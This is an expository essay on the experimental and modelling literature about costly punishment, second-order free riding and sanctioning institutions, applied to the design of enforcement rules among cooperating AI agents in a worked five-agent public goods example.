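In one experiment in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004), a participant had 100 points and could give up to 50 to a recipient who had none. An observer with 50 points could then spend some of them to fine the giver, who lost three points for each point the observer spent. About 60% of observers fined givers who gave less than half, and those who gave nothing lost 42 points on average. The fines were slightly too small to make withholding unprofitable, since givers lost an average of 8.4 points for every 10 they kept beyond an equal split.

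Fehr and Fischbacher compared punishment by victims and bystanders directly. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gained 10 points by defecting, whatever the partner did. In one condition, players could fine their own partner. In the other, they could fine only a member of a different pair, and the design prevented punishers from exchanging favours. Players took 25.2 points on average from a partner who defected, so defecting left a player clearly worse off. Outsiders took 9.3 points from someone who had defected against a cooperator, but they also took 1.8 points from cooperators, so defecting still gained a player about 2.5 points. Two such outsiders would have made defecting unprofitable, provided that neither relied on the other to punish.

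The difference may arise because people dislike being worse off than others. When a giver withholds one more point, the gap between giver and recipient widens by two points, because one gains what the other loses, but the gap between giver and outsider widens by only one. In a version of the first experiment that let either recipients or outsiders punish, recipients' fines rose about twice as fast. For every 10 points withheld, they rose by 13.6 points, compared with 6.2 for outsiders. But dislike of inequality cannot explain all punishment, because when both players in a prisoner's dilemma defected, a fifth of the observers still fined them, although both were already poorer than the observer.

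Fehr and Fischbacher asked observers to state in advance what they would do in every possible case. This produced data on offences that few people commit, but the observers may have felt less anger than an actual violation would provoke. They also had few other uses for their money, and no one could take revenge on them.

Henrich and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran experiments in 15 populations and found some willingness to punish in all of them. In every population, people punished less often as the division became more equal. How much they would give up to punish varied widely, and economic and demographic differences did not explain the variation. Populations that punished more also behaved more generously, but this correlation does not show whether punishment had taught people to share or whether people who value sharing are more willing to punish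 in its defence.

Bystanders can favor victims from their own group. Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006), in *Parochial altruism in humans*, ran the three-person experiment with members of two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea. Observers punished selfish givers from both groups but imposed much larger fines when the victim belonged to their own group. A system that relies on volunteers to punish may therefore protect agents with many allies better than those with few.

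### What punishers earn

More cooperation does not always leave people better off. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a three in four chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 units in some sessions and 3 in others, while defecting took 1 unit from the partner. In half of the sessions, players could also spend 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

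When players had the option to punish, the share of cooperative choices rose from 21% to 52% where cooperation was worth 2 units, and from 43% to 60% where it was worth 3. Average earnings did not change significantly, because the fines offset the gains from the extra cooperation. The players who punished most often tended to earn the least, and in the sessions with the smaller benefit, the five highest earners never punished. Because these players might simply have met better partners, Dreber and colleagues also looked at how players responded to a defection. Successful players tended to defect in return, while those who responded with a fine earned less.

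Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, objects that this result follows from the design. Players had to choose between punishing and cooperating in the same round, whereas most experiments let people contribute first and punish afterwards. More importantly, two people can enforce cooperation by withholding their own, so they don't need fines. In a larger group, withholding cooperation also hurts innocent members, as halting did in the five-agent game.

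The objection is a good one for groups, but other evidence on pairs supports Dreber. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, matched strong players with weak ones, on the theory that punishment might work better when the target cannot retaliate as strongly. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated, and adding punishment brought no further benefit. Under some conditions, punishment made its target more likely to defect and retaliate.

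Higher contributions had not usually led to higher earnings in earlier public goods experiments. Dreber and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found that punishment had reduced average earnings in some and made no significant difference in others. They found only one in which earnings rose, by Nikiforakis and Normann, and it included highly effective fines.

### Retaliation

Most group experiments don't let punished participants retaliate, and the results change when they can. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), participants who had been fined could pay to fine their punishers. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment. An earlier version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), reports that cooperation declined whether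 groups stayed together or kept changing. Participants also wasted much of their money on feuds.

The five-agent game shows why a small risk of revenge is enough to discourage punishers. After the fine, the deviant has 37 tokens and the punisher 27. If the deviant spends 5 tokens on revenge, it ends with 32 and leaves the punisher with 12. The group's total falls to 140, compared with 180 if nobody had reacted. The punisher has lost 20 tokens in all and needs three rounds of restored cooperation to come out ahead. Even a one-in-five chance of such revenge raises the expected cost of a fine from 5 tokens to 8, which is exactly what the punisher recovers in the next round if the deviant reforms.

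Retaliation outside the laboratory can be much worse. Accounts of the Aranda, foragers in central Australia, describe relatives of a punished person taking revenge, sometimes by killing. Among the Walbiri, also in Australia, the community decides whether an act was an offence, appoints someone to carry out the punishment and assigns others to protect that person. A software system can protect punishers more easily, by concealing who imposed a fine or by imposing it in the system's own name. However, concealment also protects agents that punish without good reason.

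### Gains over longer play

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment had only six rounds to benefit from punishment. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, argued that such experiments end too early. Fines are most common at the beginning, when there are many free riders, and become rarer as contributions rise. According to Engelmann and Nikiforakis's description of the 2008 experiment, groups that stayed together for 50 rounds cooperated more and earned more when they could punish.

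In one long experiment, punishment raised earnings, contrary to the finding that it doesn't pay for groups, but participants could not take revenge. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also ran long experiments. Punishment again raised earnings when participants could not avenge a fine. When they were free to punish almost anyone at any time, earnings showed no systematic improvement over groups that could not punish. A long horizon therefore helps only if the designer has also dealt with retaliation.

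Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, give a more cautious estimate of how soon the benefit appears. They analysed experiments from 2012 and 2013 in which 224 students played in fixed groups of four for 40 rounds. In some groups, members could pay to fine each other, and each laboratory dollar spent cut the target's earnings by 10%. In others, members could only send each other disapproval points, which had no effect on earnings, and in still others they could do neither.

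In the first seven rounds, groups with fines earned about 19 dollars less per round than groups with disapproval. In the last seven, they earned about 7 dollars more, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference in contributions was clearer. Disapproval raised contributions nearly as much as fines at first, but its effect faded until groups that used it contributed no more than groups without sanctions. By the end, groups with fines were contributing about 33 dollars more per round, out of a possible 80.

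Sparks and colleagues explain the decline as learning. Outside the laboratory, disapproval often precedes something worse, so people take notice of it until they discover that nothing follows. This does not easily explain why contributions started high and stayed high in another set of groups, where members rated their disapproval but nobody else saw the ratings. The effect came only from the earliest groups tested, and Sparks and colleagues suspect a statistical fluke.

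If AI agents learn from consequences as these students did, complaints like those on Moltbook will stop working unless something occasionally follows them.

### The dispute over punishment outside the laboratory

Many of the researchers who ran these experiments believe the results reveal a general human trait they call *strong reciprocity*, a readiness to cooperate with others and to punish those who don't, even at a personal loss and with no prospect of gain. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity: Weak or strong?*, accepts that people punish in the laboratory but denies that this explains how they cooperate elsewhere. In ethnographic studies, he found little evidence of individuals making a substantial sacrifice to punish on someone else's behalf. Small societies rely mainly on ridicule, gossip and exclusion, which put little burden on each person, or they punish together once they have agreed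 to.

Defenders of strong reciprocity replied that effective punishment is hard to observe because people seldom have to use it. The logic is sound, but critics answered that both the presence and the absence of punishment would then count as support for the theory. To test the theory, researchers need to examine how people responded to violations that did occur.

Mathew and Boyd (2011) provide the best case for Guala's critics in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*. They studied 88 cattle raids by the Turkana, herders in East Africa who have no central authority. A raiding party could include several hundred warriors, most of whom were neither relatives nor daily companions. Some warriors ran away or held back from the fighting. The community discussed each accusation, and if it found the man guilty, members of his own age group beat or fined him. The punishers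 were not necessarily the people he had endangered, so this was third-party punishment. But they acted together and with everyone's approval, which reduces both the cost to each of them and the risk of revenge. Guala can therefore cite the way the Turkana organise punishment in support of his own view.

Singh and Garfield (2022), in *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice*, studied 444 transgressions among Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia and found none in which a third party directly punished the offender. Victims and their families usually demanded payment, and outsiders acted as mediators. No payment followed in nearly a fifth of the cases, which suggests that third parties did not enforce compensation. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that third-party punishment is essential to cooperation everywhere.

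The Ju/'hoansi, foragers in southern Africa, enforced norms mostly by talking. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, examined 308 conversations and found that people corrected one another with jokes, mockery and open criticism, often as a group. Because they depend on one another for food and help, their words may carry a threat that the points in the disapproval experiment did not.

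People in cities also tend to avoid costly confrontations. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho et al., 2020) followed 257 people and collected 1,507 reports of violations. People responded by confronting offenders, but also by gossiping about them or avoiding them. *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2014) found in a field experiment that people were less likely to confront a violator when they could withhold help instead.

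The field evidence supports Guala's view that bystanders outside the laboratory seldom give up much to punish a stranger's offence on their own initiative. Among the Turkana, third parties will impose serious penalties once the community has agreed on them, but that is evidence for organised enforcement more than for an individual desire to punish.

*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) reports that people inclined to free ride punished low contributors about as much as people inclined to cooperate. The free riders also contributed more once others could punish them. The punishment result conflicts with another assumption of strong reciprocity theory, that the people who cooperate when others do are the same people who punish. A designer who selects agents for their cooperativeness should therefore test separately whether they will enforce the rules.

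### When a fine is worth its cost

Fines are most useful when the group wants to keep the deviant and has no other way to influence it without hurting everyone. In the five-agent game, a fine takes 15 tokens from the deviant and 5 from the punisher, so the group loses 20 in total. If the deviant is expelled for one round, the group also loses 20 tokens, but the deviant bears the whole loss. Contributors therefore lose less by expelling the deviant, if they can carry it out. The group loses more the longer the expulsion lasts, and a fine may be better when the deviant has skills that the others need. Agents that deal in pairs can usually do without fines, because each can stop cooperating with a partner that cheats.

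Warning a deviant once, and fining it only if it deviates again, costs the group even less on average if more than half of the warnings succeed. A successful warning saves the 20 tokens that a fine would have destroyed. If the warning fails, the group still loses 20 tokens through the fine, plus 20 in another round of deviation. Warning first also allows every agent one unpunished violation worth 12 tokens, which makes it a poor policy where deviants can return under new names. Still, Sparks and colleagues cite Ostrom's finding that communities that manage shared resources well tend to begin with mild sanctions and increase them for repeated offences. They also cite experiments in which people did better with both disapproval and fines than with either alone.

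Rewarding contributors is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive interactions promote public cooperation*, let members of fixed groups pay to reward or punish one another after each round of a public goods game. Rewards kept contributions as high as punishment did and left people with higher earnings. This result depends on a reward being worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver. An agent that can earn more by deviating than others are prepared to offer in rewards will still need a deterrent.

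Designers can also make fines less wasteful by paying them to the victims. In most of the experiments, the tokens taken from a deviant disappear. If the four contributors split a 15-token fine instead, each gets 3.75 and the punishment costs the group only the 5-token fee, so the total is 175 instead of 160. People seem to like such arrangements. In *Punitive versus compensatory reactions to injustice* (Lotz and colleagues, 2011), observers of an unfair division could punish the giver, compensate the recipient or do both. About 40% did both, 32% only compensated and 6% only punished. Paying fines to victims gives agents a motive to make false accusations, so it requires reliable evidence of the violation. And if one victim pays the whole fee, it ends with 30.75 tokens while the other three have 35.75.

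## Getting agents to pay for enforcement

Several agents can split the cost of a fine so that none of them pays much, but each can then leave its share to the others. Suppose one of the five agents keeps its tokens and each of the four contributors spends 2 tokens on fining it. If each token spent takes three from the deviant, it loses 24 tokens, twice what it gained by not contributing, and ends with 28. The contributors end with 30 each.

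### The advantage of not paying

If one contributor stops paying, the deviant still loses 18 tokens and ends with 34. It would have ended with 40 by contributing, so the smaller fine still deters it. The agent that stopped paying saves 2 tokens and gives up nothing. An agent that follows the rule but leaves others to pay for enforcing it is a *second-order free rider*.

| Contributors paying | Deviant loses | Deviant ends with | Each payer ends with | Each non-payer ends with |
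|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 28 | 30 | – |
| 3 | 18 | 34 | 30 | 32 |
| 2 | 12 | 40 | 30 | 32 |
| 1 | 6 | 46 | 30 | 32 |
| 0 | 0 | 52 | – | 32 |

The other three can reason the same way. When a second agent stops paying for punishment, the deviant loses 12 tokens, which only cancels its gain, so it has no reason to contribute. If there is any chance that the others will miss the violation, deviating is profitable on average.

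The second agent to stop paying may end up worse off, though, because if the deviant carries on, each contributor loses 8 tokens in the next round, four times what the agent saved. In a group that stays together, an agent therefore has a selfish reason to pay whenever the fine would deter the deviant only with its payment. *When Punishment Pays* finds that punishing is in the punisher's own interest under a wide range of the conditions typical of economic experiments, and concludes that it poses no second-order dilemma under those conditions.

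That still leaves open who pays. Three payers are enough, so each of the four would prefer that the other three pay, and if two hold out, the fine fails. The problem is worse in large groups. Among 50 agents, taking away a deviant's gain of 19.2 tokens costs 6.4. A victim that pays alone recovers 0.8 tokens a round, so it needs eight rounds to break even, and it can wait in the hope that one of the 48 other victims will pay first.

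Copying the highest earners eliminates payers just as it does lone punishers, even from groups that depend on them.

### Losing punishers without noticing

How fast payers fall behind depends on how often they have to punish someone. If the group has a deviant in every round, a payer falls behind by 2 tokens a round. If it has one in every hundred rounds, the average difference is 0.02 tokens, compared with earnings of about 40. Successful deterrence therefore protects payers, because they rarely have to pay for punishment.

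Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, point out that when nobody breaks the rule, agents that would punish behave and earn exactly like agents that would not. The two types therefore cannot be told apart, and their numbers change by chance, which biologists call *neutral drift*. In the simplest models of drift, the probability that a type eventually takes over the population equals its current share. So if 16 of 20 agents would pay for fines, and the developer replaces agents by copying others at random, there is a one-in-five chance that the type that would not pay takes over. Contributions would stay at 100%, and the developer would learn of the change only when a deviant arrived and nobody fined it.

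Sasaki and colleagues observe that keeping a few free riders around can help to maintain cooperation. A designer could get the same benefit from drills, by instructing an agent to deviate now and then and recording who responds. One drill in a hundred rounds lowers the group's total by an average of 0.2 tokens out of 200, not counting the cost of the fines. But a drill also leaves agents who pay for enforcement poorer than those who don't, which helps to eliminate the agents it is meant to find, so the designer should refund what they spend.

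### Punishing agents that do not punish

Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, suggested that agents might also punish those who do not punish a violation. He called this a *metanorm*, a norm about following other norms.

In the five-agent game, a non-payer saves 2 tokens, so the three payers have to take more than that from it. If each spends 0.3 tokens, the non-payer loses 2.7. But one of the three could keep its 0.3 tokens. The other two could then spend 0.06 each to take 0.36 from it. If one of those two keeps its 0.06 tokens, the last agent can spend 0.03 to take 0.09 from it, but nobody is left to fine the last agent if it doesn't. The amounts soon become trivial, but at every level an agent still saves tokens by not paying.

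Axelrod got around this by giving each agent a single trait, vengefulness, which set both its chance of punishing deviants and its chance of punishing non-punishers. In his simulation of 20 agents, each opportunity to defect came with a random probability of being seen, and an agent defected if a second trait, boldness, was higher than that probability. A defector gained 3 points and every other agent lost 1. A punisher lost 2 points and its target lost 9, whether the target had defected or had ignored a defection. After every four rounds, agents that had done much better than average left two copies and those that had done much worse left none, with occasional random changes to the copies' traits.

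With ordinary punishment alone, Axelrod's five runs ended quite differently, and he concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. When he added the metanorm, the norm became established in all five runs.

Each of those runs lasted 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They also found the norm in place after 100 generations almost every time, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

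They trace the collapse to the simulation's assumption that other agents are as likely to notice an observer ignoring a defection as they were to notice the defection itself. Once agents are cautious, they defect only when hardly anyone will see. An agent that does see can ignore the defection with little risk, because hardly anyone will notice that either. Forgiving agents therefore do slightly better, so vengefulness declines and boldness eventually becomes advantageous again. Drift has the same effect. While nobody defects, vengefulness makes no difference to what agents earn, so it can drift low enough for the next defectors to prosper.

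The result also depends on the payoffs Axelrod chose. An agent could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting, but could lose up to 171 to ordinary punishment and up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the points lost in second-order punishment to a tenth, for both the punisher and the punished, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider the lower figures more realistic, since people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at the colleagues who don't complain about it. The norm also collapsed quickly under some other procedures for choosing which agents to copy. A designer who relies on a metanorm should therefore test it with the procedure the system will use.

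Surprisingly, the norm lasted in almost all runs when the gain from defecting was raised from 3 points to 10. Agents then defected more often when others could see them, which gave the others more chances to catch agents who failed to punish. This result gives some support for drills.

The most serious objection concerns the single trait that combines following the rule with enforcing it. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this trait, because agents that followed the rule but avoided the burden of enforcing it would gain an advantage over the rest. A developer who controls every agent can build in both behaviours together, but where operators control their own agents, any of them can remove the enforcement and keep the compliance.

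An alternative is to reward punishers. *Cooperation in social dilemmas* concludes that second-order rewards may prevent free riding where second-order punishment does not. The deviant can fund these rewards if the designer transfers the 24 tokens it loses instead of destroying them. Refunding all four payers takes 8 tokens, and each then ends with 32, the same as a non-payer. Letting each payer keep the 6 tokens it took would make punishing profitable and, like paying fines to victims, encourage false accusations.

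### Copying what most agents do

If copying the most successful agents eliminates punishers, copying the most common behaviour could preserve them. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, built a model in which people do some of both. Let *p* be the share of people who punish and α the weight they give to what is common. That share grows when

*(1 − α) × payoff difference + α × (2p − 1)*

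is positive. The payoff difference is what punishers earn minus what non-punishers earn, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is negative as long as there is anyone to punish, unless people also punish non-punishers. The other term is positive when more than half of the population punishes.

Without punishment, copying the majority can sustain cooperation only if α is above 0.5. Henrich and Boyd consider that implausible, since a population that conformist would never adopt a useful innovation. Punishment needs much less support, because punishers pay only when somebody fails to cooperate. If nearly everyone cooperates and punishes, so that the only defections are mistakes, the condition is approximately

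*α > error rate × cost of punishing ÷ cost of being punished.*

If mistakes occur in 1% of cases and fines are three to one, α needs to be only about 0.0033, so people could give more than 99% of the weight to success and still keep punishing.

Second-order punishment needs an even smaller α. Second-order punishers have to act only when one agent defects by mistake and another mistakenly fails to punish it. Each further level requires another mistake, so the disadvantage of punishing shrinks geometrically. However small α is, it outweighs the disadvantage at some level. Punishment at that level then makes it advantageous to punish at the level below, and so on down to cooperation. In theory this resolves the regress in Axelrod's proposal, although it is hard to imagine people keeping track of more than one or two levels.

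The protection is weaker when punishers have a smaller majority or violations are common. With the same error rate and fines, α has to be about 0.017 if only 60% of people punish, and about 0.065 if everyone punishes but one person in five defects deliberately. When fewer than half of people punish, conformity works against punishers, so it can maintain enforcement but cannot start it. Henrich and Boyd suggest that once punishment is stable in one group, competition between groups might spread it to others.

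Conformity also preserves whatever the majority does, whether that is useful punishment, useless punishment or no punishment at all. Henrich and Boyd regard costly punishment as a side effect of conforming, a habit that serves people well in other matters by saving them from working out the best course for themselves.

A developer can imitate the mechanism by giving each new agent the earning strategy of a successful agent but the enforcement rule that most agents already follow. Nobody then has to identify which agents failed to punish. However, the developer needs to know which rules the agents follow, and drift can make this hard to determine unless the rules are written into the agents' configuration.

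Experiments with people suggest that the price of punishing affects whether a group keeps contributing as newcomers take over. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, successive generations of participants played ten rounds of a game in which they could contribute and punish. When punishing cost 1 cent, contributions stayed high. At 2 cents they fell at first but recovered after three or four generations, and at 5 cents they had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations. We can't tell from contributions alone whether the newcomers were copying the majority, but the pattern fits a model in which habit keeps people punishing only while it is cheap.

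### Withholding help from agents that do not contribute

Enforcement would need no support if agents saved money by enforcing. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) achieves this by linking the common pot to the exchange of help between agents. Agents first decide whether to contribute to the pot. Then, during a period of mutual aid, one randomly chosen member at a time needs help, and each of the others can provide it. An agent that didn't contribute has a bad record for life. One that refuses to help a member in good standing also gets a bad record, but can repair it by helping somebody later. Agents called Shunners contribute, help members with good records and refuse to help the rest.

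Suppose the five agents play one round of the public goods game and then help one another, and that help costs the giver 1 token and is worth 5 to the recipient, as before. In each period of mutual aid, an agent has a one-in-five chance of needing help, in which case it receives 20 tokens from the other four. Otherwise it pays 1 token to help somebody else. On average it gains

*(1/5 × 20) − (4/5 × 1) = 3.2 tokens.*

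A deviant gains 12 tokens by not contributing and then loses 3.2 in every period, so contributing is better if mutual aid lasts more than 3.75 periods on average. If agents accidentally fail to help 5% of the time, four periods are no longer quite enough, but five are.

Shunners have no reason to become second-order free riders, because an agent that helps everybody, including deviants, spends 1 token each time a Shunner would refuse and keep it. Mistakes wear down punishers in other models but favour Shunners here, because every accidental refusal gives them another chance to save a token. The sanction still harms the group, which loses 4 tokens whenever one agent refuses to help another.

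The same link could support fines. Panchanathan and Boyd show that the rule can stabilise any behaviour that costs less than mutual aid is worth. If agents also gave a bad record to any contributor that didn't pay its 2 tokens toward a fine, that contributor would lose more from missing a single period of mutual aid than it saved. The rule can also stabilise contributions that do more harm than good, because the condition for stability doesn't depend on the value of the common pot.

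The model assumes that all members know and agree on one another's histories. Ratings like those in the ERC-8004 registries would not meet this condition. Panchanathan and Boyd did not analyse what happens when members disagree about who cooperated, because the mathematics became intractable.

Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objects that the model leaves out agents that accept help but never give it, and argues that cooperation breaks down once they appear. The rule seems to withstand this objection as long as everyone sees every refusal. An agent that contributes but never helps loses its good record the first time another agent needs help. If mutual aid lasts five periods on average, this agent can expect about 4.8 tokens in help, while a Shunner gains 16. Fowler's objection is much stronger where refusals often go unseen.

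The link is also difficult to introduce into a population that already exchanges help without regard to contributions. A few Shunners would refuse to help most of the others for not contributing. The others don't recognise that reason, so they would see the Shunners as refusing to help people in good standing and would stop helping them. Panchanathan and Boyd found that Shunners could not spread under these conditions even if they met one another somewhat more often than by chance. A designer should therefore announce the link before agents start dealing with one another, or change the rule for all of them at once.

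### Punishing to show trustworthiness

An agent that pays to impose a fine may also recover that cost from those who see it punish. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) starts from the idea that some agents lose less by punishing than others. Agents that expect to gain from honest dealing over a long period also tend to gain from deterring cheats, while agents that plan to cheat do not.

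Suppose a sixth agent watches the five play and can fine the deviant for 5 tokens. If it means to deal honestly with the group for a long time, it might recover 3 tokens through better behaviour later, so the fine really costs it 2. If it means to cheat somebody and leave, the fine costs it the full 5. Now suppose other agents prefer partners that punish, and that being chosen is worth 4 tokens. Only the honest agent gains by punishing, so the others are right to trust it. In general, punishment is informative when

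*net cost to an honest agent < value of being chosen < net cost to a dishonest agent.*

If being chosen were worth 1 token, neither would punish, and if it were worth 6, both would.

Jordan and colleagues tested this with a two-stage experiment. In the first stage, a participant saw one person refuse to share money with another and could pay to punish the selfish person. In the second, a different participant learned what the first had done and decided how much money to entrust to them. The experimenters multiplied that amount, and the first participant chose how much to return. People entrusted more to those who had punished, and punishers returned more than non-punishers.

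When participants could also help the victim directly, they punished less often, and punishing was a weaker signal of how they would behave, while helping was a strong one. The main difficulty for a designer is that an agent punishes to impress others only if it has no better way to impress them, so a good public record of helpfulness may remove the incentive to enforce. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with language-model agents.

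A cheat may also value trust more than an honest agent does. If it can take 30 tokens from whoever trusts it, it can profit by spending 5 tokens to fine someone and earn that trust. A designer who lets punishing count toward an agent's standing should limit how much trust an agent can gain from one fine. And because the reward depends on others seeing the punishment, agents will prefer to punish violations that have an audience, which may not be the ones that do the most damage.

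### Sharing the duty by lot

In *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) give every contributor the same chance of being on duty as a punisher in a given round, instead of treating each agent as either a punisher or a non-punisher. If at least one contributor is on duty, every deviant in the group pays a fine, and those on duty split the cost of punishing. In their model, punishers spend as much as deviants lose, so punishing is three times as expensive as in the earlier examples.

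Full cooperation is stable in the five-agent game if

*fine × [1 − (1 − d)⁴] > 12,*

where *d* is each contributor's chance of being on duty. The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one of the four contributors is on duty, so this is again the deterrence condition, with an empty rota in place of a missed violation.

| Chance that a contributor is on duty | Chance that somebody is on duty | Fine must exceed |
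|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 34.9 |
| 25% | 68% | 17.6 |
| 50% | 94% | 12.8 |
| 100% | 100% | 12 |

At the minimum fine, each contributor pays an average of 3 tokens per violation in every row, but the risk to an individual varies. With a 10% chance of duty, the punisher would usually be alone and owe 34.9 tokens, more than the 32 it has. With a 50% chance, a punisher that happens to be alone would owe 12.8 tokens.

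The scheme works only when contributors are already common. For example, with a fine of 20 tokens and half of the contributors on duty on average, contributing spreads in a large, well-mixed population only if more than about 77% of agents already contribute. Below that, the few punishers have to pay for too many fines. Universal defection remains stable no matter how large the fine is.

Rotation matters most when agents interact only with their neighbours. Chen and colleagues placed agents on a grid and compared assigning punishment duty at random with fixing each agent's role. When contributors were permanently punishers or permanently non-punishers, the two types drifted into separate areas, and deviants could defeat each type separately. When contributors swapped roles, at random or after every round, they took over the whole grid. Making every contributor punish all the time could also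 fail, because punishers facing many deviants lost too much of their payoff. On the grid, very high fines reduced cooperation for the same reason.

Despite its title, the paper does not show why an agent would accept its turn to punish. In the model, every contributor punishes when drawn, though one that secretly never did would earn more than the others. Still, a rota with a public draw makes this failure easier to police because it identifies who should have punished, which is hard to determine when anyone may do so. Others can then record a failure to punish as they would a failure to contribute. In the five-agent game, a designer could have the contributors take turns spending 5 tokens on a 15-token fine. If violations were spread evenly, each contributor would pay an average of 1.25 tokens per violation, less than the 2 tokens the example began with.

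### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What agents or the designer must know | What else it depends on | Can it start with a few enforcers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing non-punishers | Who saw a violation and ignored it | Agents that punish deviants also punish non-punishers | No |
| Copying the majority | Which enforcement rule is most common | New agents imitate existing ones | No |
| Withholding help | Who contributed and who refused to help whom | Agents need help repeatedly and can refuse one another | Not where agents already help regardless of contributions |
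| Signalling trustworthiness | Who punished and why | Agents choose their partners and lack better evidence about them | Yes, if others already trust punishers more |
| Drawing lots | Whose turn it is | Agents accept their turn | No |

A developer who runs all the agents can either set the rule by which they copy one another or assign enforcement duty at random, and needs little information about how individual agents behave. If independent operators run the agents, neither method is safe unless agents that opt out face some consequence. Withholding help is then the better choice if records are reliable and agents stay long enough to need one another. Signalling suits markets in which agents meet once but can look up how a prospective partner treated others. Punishing non-punishers requires the most information, and attempts to reproduce Axelrod's result give little reason to rely on this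 method alone.

Most of these remedies are better at preserving enforcement than creating it, so a designer should launch a system with enforcers in the majority. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles note in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* that a lone enforcer that punishes every deviant it meets will usually not survive. They propose that agents punish together when doing so is worthwhile. Agents can also pay into a common fund before any violation occurs, but they then have to be persuaded to contribute.

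## Setting up a sanctioning institution

In *pool punishment*, members pay a levy into a common fund before each round, and whoever runs the fund spends it on fining deviants. The fines in the earlier examples were *peer punishment*, which individual members decide on and pay for after a violation. Because pool punishment collects the money first, a designer can see which agents will pay for enforcement and which skip the levy before anyone deviates, even if all five agents go on to contribute to the pot.

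Such a fund is a basic *sanctioning institution*, a standing arrangement with rules for judging violations, imposing sanctions and paying for both.

### The price of a standing fund

Suppose each of the five agents pays a levy of 2 tokens out of earlier earnings and then contributes its 20 tokens as usual. If all comply, each receives 40 from the pot and ends with 38. Peer punishment would leave them with 40, because nobody would have to punish. The fund therefore costs the group 10 tokens a round even when everyone complies.

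In return, the group notices when it loses enforcers. A contributor that skips the levy ends with 40 tokens instead of 38, so a fine of more than 2 tokens removes its reason to skip. To know whom to fine, the operator only has to compare a list of payments with a list of members, whereas a metanorm requires finding out who saw a violation and ignored it.

An agent that pays neither the levy nor its contribution ends with 52 before any fine, so the fine has to exceed 14 to deter it. If each token spent takes three from the deviant, the other four agents' levies pay for a fine of 24, which is enough to deter one deviant but not two.

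| Deviants | Levies collected | Largest fine on each deviant | Each deviant ends with | What one would get by complying instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24 | 28 | 38 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 35 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 22 |

Two deviants are each worse off than under full compliance, but neither gains by being the first to comply again. The operator can solve this by keeping a reserve. If it has saved the 10 tokens from one quiet round, it has 16 to spend and can take 24 from each deviant. Each then ends with 20 and would do better to comply. Once the reserve is big enough, the operator can refund unspent levies, which brings the payoff from full compliance back to 40.

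Most models of pool punishment include neither a reserve nor refunds, so they tend to overstate how much the fund needs to cost. Some also overstate its strength by charging every deviant the full fine, no matter how many deviants there are.

### Starting a fund

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva et al., 2011) models peer punishment and fund-based punishment together. Groups of five, drawn from a population of 100, play a game in which each contribution is tripled and goes to the other members. Agents can contribute without punishing, deviate, punish others directly, pay into a punishment fund, or stay out of the game for a fixed income. They usually copy whoever earns more and occasionally try another strategy at random.

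The option to stay out comes from *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007), which used it to explain how peer punishment could begin. A lone punisher among deviants loses money. But if agents who stay out earn more than deviants do among themselves, agents leave the game until few deviants remain. If a few contributors then meet, they do well and others imitate them, and punishers among them may become established before deviants return. When Sigmund and colleagues made participation compulsory, deviants took over under either kind of punishment.

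When participation was voluntary and the fund did not also fine contributors that had not paid the levy, peer punishers made up about 95% of the population in the long run and pool punishers about 0.3%. When the fund did fine those contributors, pool punishers took over almost completely, although average income was lower. These figures apply when agents always copy higher earners and rarely experiment.

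Voluntary participation may not be enough to establish pool punishment in a very large population, where chance is unlikely to produce the first group of payers. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, found that pool punishment never emerged from a few payers in such a population, even when agents could stay out. They added a second fund that rewards contributors, and an outside source tops up what its members pay in. Agents that pay for punishment get a larger share of the rewards, which lets them spread while they are rare. Once they are common, they do better than the agents paying for the rewards, and the reward fund disappears. A designer could imitate this with a temporary subsidy that gives early payers more than their 2-token levy and ends when most agents pay.

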